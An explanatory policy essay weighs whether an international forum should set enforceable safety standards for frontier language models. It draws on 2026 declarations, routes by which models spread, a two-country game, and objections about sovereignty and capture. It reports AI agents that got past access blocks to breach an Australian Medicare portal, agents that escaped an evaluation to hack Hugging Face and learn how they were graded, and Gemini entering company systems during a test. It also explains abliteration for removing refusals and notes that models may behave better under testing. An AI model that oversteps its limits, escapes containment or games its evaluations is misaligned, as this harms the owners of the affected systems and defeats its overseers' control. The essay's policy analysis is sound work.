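# Should an International AI Forum Set Safety Standards with Real Leverage over the Spread of Large Language Models?

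## What is proposed, and how language models spread

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page appeal about the most capable AI systems. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published the appeal. He had initiated it with Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, according to his accompanying announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited security flaws and entered real-world computer systems without authorisation.

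They made three requests. First, companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. Pre-deployment testing checks a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before release. Independent evaluation is done by people whom the developer does not control and who have enough access to judge the risk. Second, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Third, UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stricter duties begin.

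Such an institution would be a forum, meaning a standing international body or regular meeting of states, companies or both that can adopt common texts on AI. A forum need not have any power to compel, and the signatories, whose request uses the verb "explore", did not ask for one that does. They also did not define "frontier" or name any thresholds, and they addressed the demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can require an unwilling company to test.

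The first signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The text stayed open for endorsement, and about thirty countries had signed by 2 November, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (Teraz.sk, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September; France has since joined. The United States sees no need for global controls, while China does not oppose oversight within a UN framework, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own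 plan to broker an agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the governments with the most direct legal power over them were outside the Call. Støre has conceded that international control cannot succeed without those two countries, as Eriksen reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (2026) for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. In the same article, Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, said that Støre's signature does not govern what an American company explores or develops.

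Some of the absentees signed a different text seven weeks later. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. It refers to the Call as part of its groundwork. The list does not include the United States, China, Google or any Chinese developer.

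### Models, weights and the frontier

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the fragment that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more likely. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can translate, write software and answer questions about medicine. Developers then train it further, on examples and on graded attempts at tasks, so that it follows instructions, uses other software and declines dangerous requests.

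This last stage changes the same weights as the earlier one. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model or retrain it until it no longer refuses any request. Abliteration, which takes less computation, finds the internal signal that accompanies refusal and removes it. In the Dutch government's text of the declaration, developers acknowledge the risk from abliteration by name and say that any response should preserve the benefits of openly available models.

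The weights are hard to produce but easy to copy. Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a great deal of money, but the result is a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Running the model takes a server or two with specialised chips, which a mid-sized company can easily afford.

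A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today, though it can still do as much harm as before. Rules for frontier models need a threshold, which is usually set in one of two ways. The first is to count the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A developer knows that figure before release, but it becomes a less reliable guide to danger as better training methods produce more capable models with less computation. The second is to test for particular abilities, such as breaking into a protected network. These tests measure the abilities people are worried about, but they can be run only after the model exists, and a poor test can miss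 an ability the model has.

### How a model reaches its users and other developers

Models spread by at least six routes, and what differs between them is who can still intervene once the model is out.

Most people use language models as a hosted service. The weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the user sends text and gets text back. The developer can screen requests, close an account, alter the model, or switch it off for everyone at once, though nobody can take back answers that users have already received. The government of the country where the developer operates can order it to take any of these steps. Other governments have less control, but they can refuse market access, the legal permission to sell or offer a product in a country, and try to block the service at the border.

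In cloud resale, a firm such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the model in its own data centres and sells access to its customers. Either the cloud company or, within the terms of their contract, the developer can end the supply, so a regulator has two companies it can approach. Misuse can be harder to detect, because cloud companies often promise customers that the developer will not see their traffic.

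Some customers, such as banks and defence ministries, want to run the model on their own machines and pay for a licensed copy. The developer can cancel the licence, stop sending updates and go to court, but it usually cannot shut down the copy remotely. Technical locks help a little. A developer can encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware or stop working after a set date. Without such a lock, only the customer and the courts of the customer's country can stop the model.

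An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer posts the weights on a public site, and users copy them, modify them and post their own versions. The site can take the page down, which stops new downloads from that address, and companies that sell access to the model from their own servers can stop offering it. But no one can recall the copies on private disks, and the download doesn't include any filters that the developer ran around its own hosted version.

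A rival can imitate a hosted model without obtaining its file. In a practice known as distillation, the rival sends the model many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. This gives the rival part of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the new model does not have to reproduce the original's refusals. While the rival is collecting answers, the first developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts. Once the new model is trained, only the rival, its business partners and the government it answers to can stop it.

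The last route is theft, by a hacker or by an employee with the right access. The developer can only guard against this beforehand, through security. After the theft, it is up to the police and courts wherever the thief is, and they are unlikely to act if the thief works for that state.

One route can also lead to another. Even if a developer offers a model only as a hosted service, others may imitate its abilities or steal the model itself. In the Paris Declaration, developers promised to build in a way of halting any operations "within their control", even while a model is still in training or only their own staff are using it. This pledge covers hosted services well and resale through a cloud in part, but it leaves out downloaded, imitated and stolen models, which are outside the developer's control. For those routes, a standard has to take effect before release or, in the case of theft,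 before the model is stolen.

### The parts of a standards system

A shared standard is a written requirement that several countries or companies accept and that someone can use to check a model or a developer. It has little effect by itself. In established industries, it is one part of a five-part system. For medical devices such as pacemakers in the European Union, the first part is a written safety requirement, and the second is a set of tests that show whether a device meets it. A specialised organisation, called a notified body, reviews the manufacturer's evidence and issues the certificate. A public authority decides which organisations may do that work and can withdraw its permission. Another authority monitors the market and can order unsafe devices off it.

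For a language model, the requirement might be that it gives a person without training in biology no material help in making a dangerous pathogen, even when that person tries to get round its refusals. The test would have to specify the tasks, the number of hours skilled attackers spend on them, what counts as "material" help, and what result is a pass. A certifier would examine the results and issue a certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, developer or country meets a standard. An accreditation body would vouch for the certifier's competence and independence. A regulator would decide what happens to a model that fails.

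Each part guards against a weakness in the others. If the requirement is vague, a developer can pick a test it is sure to pass. Without accreditation, it can choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers have an incentive to be lenient because developers usually pay them. Without an authority to act on the results, a failed test provides information but leads to no enforcement.

This arrangement is harder to apply to language models because, unlike a pacemaker, which leaves the factory as the certifier saw it, a model and what people can do with it may change after certification. Its developer may update it every few weeks, users find new ways to get more out of it, and anyone with the weights can modify it. A certificate would therefore cover only one version, with one set of safeguards, on one date.

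The Call only partly specifies these five parts. Its signatories want common standards, mandatory tests and "qualified evaluators", but they do not say who would decide that an evaluator is qualified. Their proposed institution would enable verification, which might or might not include issuing certificates. It would also convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but the Call does not say what the states would then do. The Paris Declaration is more definite about authority and gives it to national bodies instead. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The section addressed to developers is weaker, since it commits them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

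### Standards, laws, treaties and statements

Standards, laws and treaties differ in who has to obey them, though news reports often use the words loosely. A standard is a technical text, and following it is voluntary unless something else makes it compulsory, such as a contract, an insurer's condition or a law that refers to it. A law, such as the AI Act, binds the people and companies within a state's jurisdiction and is enforced through courts and penalties. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and usually applies to companies only after those states write it into their own law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no tests for frontier models.

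A statement of principles records what its signatories intend or believe. Some signatories state explicitly that the text is not legally binding. When the British and Norwegian AI ministers agreed in November 2026 to work together on testing and evaluation, they stated in the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Other statements sound firmer than they are. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies and Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen's hostile account, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), points out that the companies' boards will oversee the audits themselves, and that no public body is responsible for collecting reports or punishing a breach.

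The Call belongs with the statements. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told Eriksen that it contains no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions, and called it a promise to make rules rather than the rules themselves. This is accurate but a weak criticism, because the text's main request is that states look into building something. Treaties often begin with statements of this sort, though many such statements come to nothing.

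What states might build depends on three separate questions. The first is whether countries should share standards, so that a model tested in Singapore meets the same requirement in Canada, or each write their own. The second is whether a developer that fails the standard, or a state that shelters it, should lose something it cares about. This would require leverage, which is the power to impose a penalty, or withhold a benefit, large enough to change a developer's or a state's decision. The third is who should hold that power. A forum could hold it directly, or it could write the requirement and leave the fines, bans and refusals of access to national governments, which already have the courts and inspectors to carry them out.

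## Why shared standards might be needed

The argument for shared standards with leverage behind them has four premises:

1. Some of the harm that AI models do crosses borders.
2. A country or company that takes precautions alone bears the cost, while others share the benefit.
3. National rules and company promises leave gaps.
4. Common rules with force behind them would close enough of those gaps to justify the trouble.

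A person can accept some of these premises and still reject the conclusion. For example, someone who doubts only that enforcement would help might want countries to exchange research and incident reports without any penalties.

### Harm that crosses borders

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software and often the internet. This one was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare,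 the public health insurance scheme, where it used the public reporting page to make the server carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. It reportedly got past repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. OpenAI's staff later found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

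The Australian government learned of the breach very late. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not write to Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, takes security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, three months after the breach itself. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, and the government for the last nine days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI has conceded that it should have shared its preliminary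 findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Other incidents came before and after it. In May, OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public repository from which programmers install code, and tried to upload malicious software. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, which Google disclosed four months later, on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it took to be within the scope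 of the test. Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

Sceptics can fairly answer that little harm came of these incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, most not known to have caused real-world harm. Human hackers also attack foreign computers every day, and states deal with them through criminal law and police cooperation. But the premise is only that harm can cross a border, and the Medicare breach establishes that. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence either way about how bad the harm could become. InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said the risks lie mainly in cybersecurity for now, but warned that terrorists might later use powerful models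 to make biological weapons.

The Medicare agent was running on the developer's side and needed only an internet connection to reach Australia. OpenAI had not sold it, licensed it or posted its weights, which are the usual ways models spread. The breach would still have happened if Australia had refused the company market access. A standard that applies only once a model goes on sale would miss this kind of harm. To prevent it, a standard would have to cover how developers test models and use them internally.

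### A game with two countries

Scientists from China and the West who met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety called AI safety a "global public good" in a statement reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute to it, so each has a reason to leave the contributing to others. A small game shows when this problem arises.

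Two countries, A and B, each choose to be strict or lax with their AI developers. If only one is lax, its developers release sooner and win business, so that country gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both make the same choice, neither gains an advantage. Each lax country also causes accidents and misuse that do harm *h* to itself and to the other country. The table gives A's result first in each cell and B's second.

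| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 0, 0 | −3 − *h*, 3 − *h* |
| **A is lax** | 3 − *h*, −3 − *h* | −2*h*, −2*h* |

When *h* = 1 and B is strict, A gets 0 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets −4 by being strict and −2 by being lax. Either way, A gets 2 more by being lax, and because the game is symmetrical, so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore choose to be lax and get −2 each, although they would each get 0 if both were strict.

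The same reasoning works for other values of *h*. Moving from strict to lax changes a country's own result by 3 − *h*, whatever the other country does. When *h* is below 3, laxity is the dominant choice, meaning the one that gives the better result in every case. Yet for any *h* above zero, each country is 2*h* better off when both are strict than when both are lax. When *h* is above 3, strictness is the dominant choice. With *h* = 4, a country that is lax alone gets −1 instead of 0, and a country facing a lax rival gets −8 by being lax and −7 by being strict. Both countries therefore choose to be strict without a forum.

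Much of the dispute over a forum is therefore about *h*, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks *h* is close to zero will see little to gain from an agreement and much to lose in negotiating and policing it. Someone who thinks it is enormous, and expects governments to see this too, should focus on convincing them of the danger, since a convinced government would restrain its developers for its own sake. A forum that can change behaviour is most useful between these extremes, where the harm is serious but smaller than the advantage of going ahead alone.

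In practice, governments act on their own estimates, which differ widely. Donald Trump has dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax", while the EU backed the Call for Control (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Suppose A puts *h* at 1 and B puts it at 5. B will be strict whatever A does. A can see this and expects to gain 2 by being lax, so it has no reason to sign an agreement. B can't credibly threaten to become lax in return, because by its own estimate that would leave it worse off, at −10 instead of −8. The country that worries more therefore has less bargaining power if all it can offer is to match the other's restraint.

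There are two ways to move A away from laxity. One is to change A's mind about *h*. Virkkunen expects this to happen, and told the same interviewer that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would come back to the question quite soon. The other is to penalize laxity. The penalty must be larger than 3 − *h*, with *h* as A sees it, so here it must exceed 2. It must be larger still for a government that fears the technology less.

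Some evidence suggests that real developers compete in this way. Virkkunen has warned that fierce competition leads companies to bring insufficiently tested products to market. Washington and Beijing have both rejected calls to slow down, arguing that it would put them at a disadvantage. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since published an essay arguing for a slower pace so that safety research can catch up, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed the idea. These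 rivals each want everyone to slow down but keep going in the meantime, much as the players do when *h* is below 3.

The weakest assumption in the game is that being lax brings an advantage of 3. The advantage may be smaller, or may even lie with caution. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and hostile governments, and Virkkunen argues that regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. If the advantage of being lax were 1 instead of 3, any *h* above 1 would be enough to keep both countries strict. This is a serious objection, and it should become stronger as courts and customers respond to the incidents. Still, the developers had the same reasons for care before the summer of 2026, and several of them ran tests from which their models escaped.

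The game is also played only once, whereas countries deal with each other repeatedly. With *h* = 1, a country that abandons joint strictness gains 2 in that round, but gets −2 in every later round if its rival then turns lax for good. A government that cares enough about the future would therefore keep its word without an outside enforcer. This works only if each side can find out what the other is doing, and OpenAI needed up to eight weeks to notice what its own agent had done. So even without an outside enforcer, countries would need a reliable way to learn about each other's incidents.

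### What national rules and company promises leave open

There was no settled procedure for whom OpenAI should contact in Canberra or how quickly. Australia only recently proposed a legal duty to report rogue AI incidents, in a consultation paper described in Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026), and the government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In the United States, the main commitment is the White House accord, which has no formal enforcement mechanism.

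Voluntary arrangements also depend on the developer's home government. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, until 11 October, the Trump administration was blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. Even if the laboratories were willing, Britain had no early access while the block lasted, and nothing prevents Washington from imposing another.

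The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and Virkkunen's reply to those who want more is that it is enough. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October she described the Act as adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The EU reasons that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of very large fines or even bans, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). The Commission also told Soares that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. On that reading, those duties cover the testing stage, where this year's trouble began.

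Lawyers are less sure. Gianmarco Gori, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the EU's AI Office can use its powers over a model still in testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes that the Office has the powers but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can answer an order to withdraw a model by announcing that it has shut that model down and moved to another. These powers may soon be tested, because the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Brussels has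 already admitted that OpenAI failed to file a report on the RubyGems incident that the Act required.

Even if Virkkunen is right, the Act protects mainly Europeans. Its strongest sanctions work on companies that want to sell in Europe, so they have little effect on a developer that does not. The Australian government also does not learn of a break-in at its health portal from a report filed in Brussels. Virkkunen appears to accept this, because in the same week she called for international rules, and she has pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. Her claim is more convincing as an argument that Europe needs no new law of its own than as an argument against shared standards.

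She also says that the United States is arriving at protections like Europe's anyway, through its courts and state law (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). This is a better argument against a forum, though she may not have meant it as one. If the large jurisdictions are converging on their own, a new institution might add little. Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, by contrast, considers country-by-country laws on particular problems such as deepfakes or hacking insufficient, and would accept an imperfect international body over trusting the companies. Convergence could well produce similar duties in many places, but probably slowly, since courts usually act after the damage. Each country would also still have its own reports and tests unless somebody arranged for countries to share them.

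### Whether common rules would close the gaps

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists from 34 countries published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning. David Lie of the University of Toronto, one of the people behind the letter, said they wrote it because models breaking containment during testing had become a concern (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

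The signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt much stronger containment at once, starting by "airgapping" the models (disconnecting them from the internet). They also want an international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, to standardise good practice for the harder case, in which a model needs outside access, and to keep a record of containment failures. They want developers to be required to report such failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

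News coverage made the proposal sound tougher than it is. The scientists support a common standard and a common register. The Reuters headline describes the body as "enforcing" standards, but the scientists name no penalty and do not say who would compel a developer to report. Other proposals go further. The scientists in Venice suggested making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has floated an international "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and release.

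Had the letter's proposals been in force this year, proper airgapping would have kept the agents that attacked Hugging Face off the internet. It would not have suited the Medicare agent, because researching public spending is hardly possible offline. Rules for agents of that kind have to specify what a connected model may do and what must stop it. The scientists call this a significant challenge and leave it to the new body. Reporting is simpler. Under a duty to notify victims within three days of discovery, Canberra would have learned of the incident in mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. However, OpenAI would not have noticed the incident any sooner, and the data would already have been taken.

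Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the incidents were "totally preventable" and came from poor oversight and design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

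LeCun is probably right about much of this. The signatories themselves accept that the incidents can be seen as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary cybersecurity, though they think more predictable models are also needed. But his remark about the agents goes too far. OpenAI asked one of them to research medical spending, and it kept going after the website had repeatedly refused it access. It pursued its task by means nobody had approved, which is a problem with the model as well as the sandbox.

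But if LeCun is right that every incident was an engineering failure, shared standards would be easier to write, because engineers know how to specify and check a secure enclosure, while nobody yet knows how to certify a model's intentions. Well-funded companies would still have neglected precautions that were available to them, and the exchange between OpenAI's employees and its executives suggests that this happened because precautions take time and the release date was close. LeCun's diagnosis therefore fits the game rather well. His other belief, that the danger is small, does count against a forum, because if *h* is close to zero, better security and the ordinary courts may be enough.

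The hardest problem for the fourth premise is that OpenAI never filed its report in Brussels, even though the duty was binding and the regulator had the power to fine. Writing the same duty into an international text would add little unless some government were readier to punish a breach than the EU has been so far. A common rule also binds only those who accept it, so however it is worded, a country that stays outside keeps its advantage of 3 and goes on harming everyone else. Whether common rules would close enough of the gaps depends on whether the countries that adopt them can impose a penalty on outsiders that exceeds what they gain by staying out.

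## Objections to giving a forum this power

A penalty big enough to change the behaviour of a government or a large company can do serious damage if the rule behind it is bad or the wrong people control it. Some critics of a forum oppose any shared standard, even a voluntary one. Others would accept shared standards but not penalties for ignoring them. Many object only to one design, usually a body that must approve every model before release, and might accept another.

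### Sovereignty and the cost of delay

The most powerful critic is the United States government. Before ministers of the G20 (nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union) met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would ask them to create no new institutions for governing AI. American officials wanted other countries not to set up any bodies that could write rules, and they were not proposing rules of their own, as Stan noted in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

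The position dates back at least to the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation and the United States declined to sign an international statement. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a UN meeting that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

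In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and he compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise the world left unrealised for decades.

IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20* (2026) reports the economic case that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, put to the G20 ministers. He said that new medicines and aircraft can take years to win approval, whereas AI companies release new models every two months. He argued that an "FDA for AI", named after the American regulator that approves medicines, would leave models stuck in a long queue. He doubted that the young founders of Google and Meta could have got through such a process, and he wanted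 governments to regulate products once their effects were better understood.

The objection that approval would delay new models is stronger the longer approval takes. If a developer finishes a model every two months and approval takes six, three newer models are waiting when the first is released. Some of them may fix flaws in the version people are still using, so the delay can make users less safe. A two-week review would take up only about a quarter of the time between models, and less if testers started before training ended.

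Sacks was arguing only against a forum that approves each model, which the signatories of the Call did not ask for. He told the same session that governments could consider disclosures and audits. His preference for waiting until the effects are clear suits products that a company can withdraw, but not open-weight models. Waiting also would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which was never a product.

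The G20 ministers agreed on a text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), that is milder than the American request. They call on members to preserve national sovereignty, rely on existing regulators where they can, write new rules only to fill gaps, and weigh the drawbacks of delaying adoption. But the ministers also endorse performance-based standards, including international ones, and accept new rules for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. A model that escapes from a test into other people's computers is arguably such a problem. All G20 members backed the principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Australia, Canada and Germany were among them and signed the Call less than three weeks later.

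Washington accepts some standards at home. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that cites the White House, says American developers have agreed with the administration to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 and to hire an external auditor. The administration has also made a deal with China on AI incidents, which *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) calls narrow. That deal weakens Kratsios's claim that an international effort must be either symbolic or a sacrifice. If two governments promise to warn each other when an AI agent escapes human control, both learn something useful and neither gives up the right to make its own laws. The American position may also shift, since *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026)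 reports divisions over AI policy inside the administration.

UN official Amandeep Singh Gill answered Kratsios in 2025 that the UN's plans were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. That answer works for a forum that only writes standards and leaves penalties to its members. But no forum with leverage can satisfy a government that refuses any outside pressure on what its developers release, because leverage over a state is outside pressure. The other countries can only go ahead without the United States or wait for it to change its mind.

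### Rules that suit the largest developers

Kratsios also said in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Large AI developers are well placed to do this. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, they can send staff to years of committee meetings, and fixed compliance costs hurt them less than they hurt small rivals.

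American building codes provide a precedent. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many state and local governments write into law, considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of those makers, could not claim immunity from competition law for its part in the campaign. In 1982 the Court had held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under competition law after volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device, arranged an interpretation of the society's code that made a new competitor's device look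 unsafe.

The steel makers cared about the vote because governments had made the code compulsory. A company gains more by controlling the wording of a standard when the standard has more leverage, so the risk of capture is mainly an objection to enforcement.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked the UN Security Council for international standards in September 2026. Altman wanted common ways of measuring capabilities and classifying incidents, and Amodei wanted narrow agreements and a system of verification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A sceptic can reply that their companies already run tests of this kind, so a rule requiring them would add little burden. This is weak evidence about their motives, since a company that sincerely feared its rivals' carelessness would ask for the same things.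 Support for rules that did burden them, such as outside access to models that only their own staff use, would be stronger evidence.

In the United States, the companies may get to write the standards themselves. Daws reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) that, under the White House accord with six frontier developers, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. National arrangements therefore also risk capture by industry, and a forum that adopted the American companies' standards would take on the same risk.

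How much a standard would burden small developers depends on where the threshold lies. The European Union's figure is 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. With chips that can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that rate and rent for $2 an hour, reaching it would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. If an evaluation cost $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 7 per cent to the cost of the smallest training run above the threshold and 0.1 per cent to a run costing $1 billion. A start-up that builds an application on somebody else's model would pay nothing. The young founders Sacks has in mind would mostly be exempt, at least until cheaper chips bring the threshold within their reach.

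Regulators can also reduce fees for small companies. The FDA, which Sacks cites as a warning, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. Exempting small developers from the test itself is riskier than waiving their fees, because their models can acquire dangerous abilities through distillation.

Competition law is a problem even if everyone's motives are good. Rival developers who agree to release models more slowly are agreeing to restrict supply, and such agreements are highly suspect under both American and European law. An agreement on how to test whether a model helps people make pathogens carries less legal risk, because each company still decides when to release and what to charge. If Amodei's competitors turned his call for a slower pace into a private pact, it would be closer to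 an agreement to restrict supply. Governments can remove most of this risk by making the rule themselves, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. A forum made up only of companies cannot give its members that protection.

Membership rules can partly protect a forum from control by one interest group. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, allows no interest group more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A forum could copy this limit and publish its drafts and votes. It would still depend on developers for advice, because few people elsewhere have worked with the most capable models.

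### A poor test that becomes compulsory

Sacks called AI "too dynamic and fast-moving" for advance approval, and the Carolina Principles commit the ministers to revising requirements that no longer fit the technology. People who favour regulation can also worry about setting standards too early, because current tests cannot show that a frontier model is safe. A binding standard written now might keep a poor test in use for years while developers learned to pass it.

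Companies may tune their products to a regulator's test, as European carmakers did. Until 2017, laboratories measured new cars' emissions on a gentle driving cycle that regulators had devised decades earlier. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars on the road emitted about 9 per cent more carbon dioxide than the official figures in 2001, and about 42 per cent more in 2015. Volkswagen went further and installed software that recognised the test and fully controlled nitrogen oxides only during it. A language model that can tell a test from ordinary use might also behave better during the test, even if nobody programmed it to.

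A weak test has some value, but people can easily lose that value by trusting the test too much. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches half of those and never fails a safe model. Ninety-five models pass, 5 of them dangerous, so the share of dangerous models on the market falls from 10 per cent to about 5. But suppose buyers used to take precautions that prevented half the harm from a dangerous model, and they stop once a model has a certificate. Five dangerous models without precautions do as much harm as 10 with them, so the test has not reduced the harm. If the precautions had prevented more than half the harm, the certificate would increase it.

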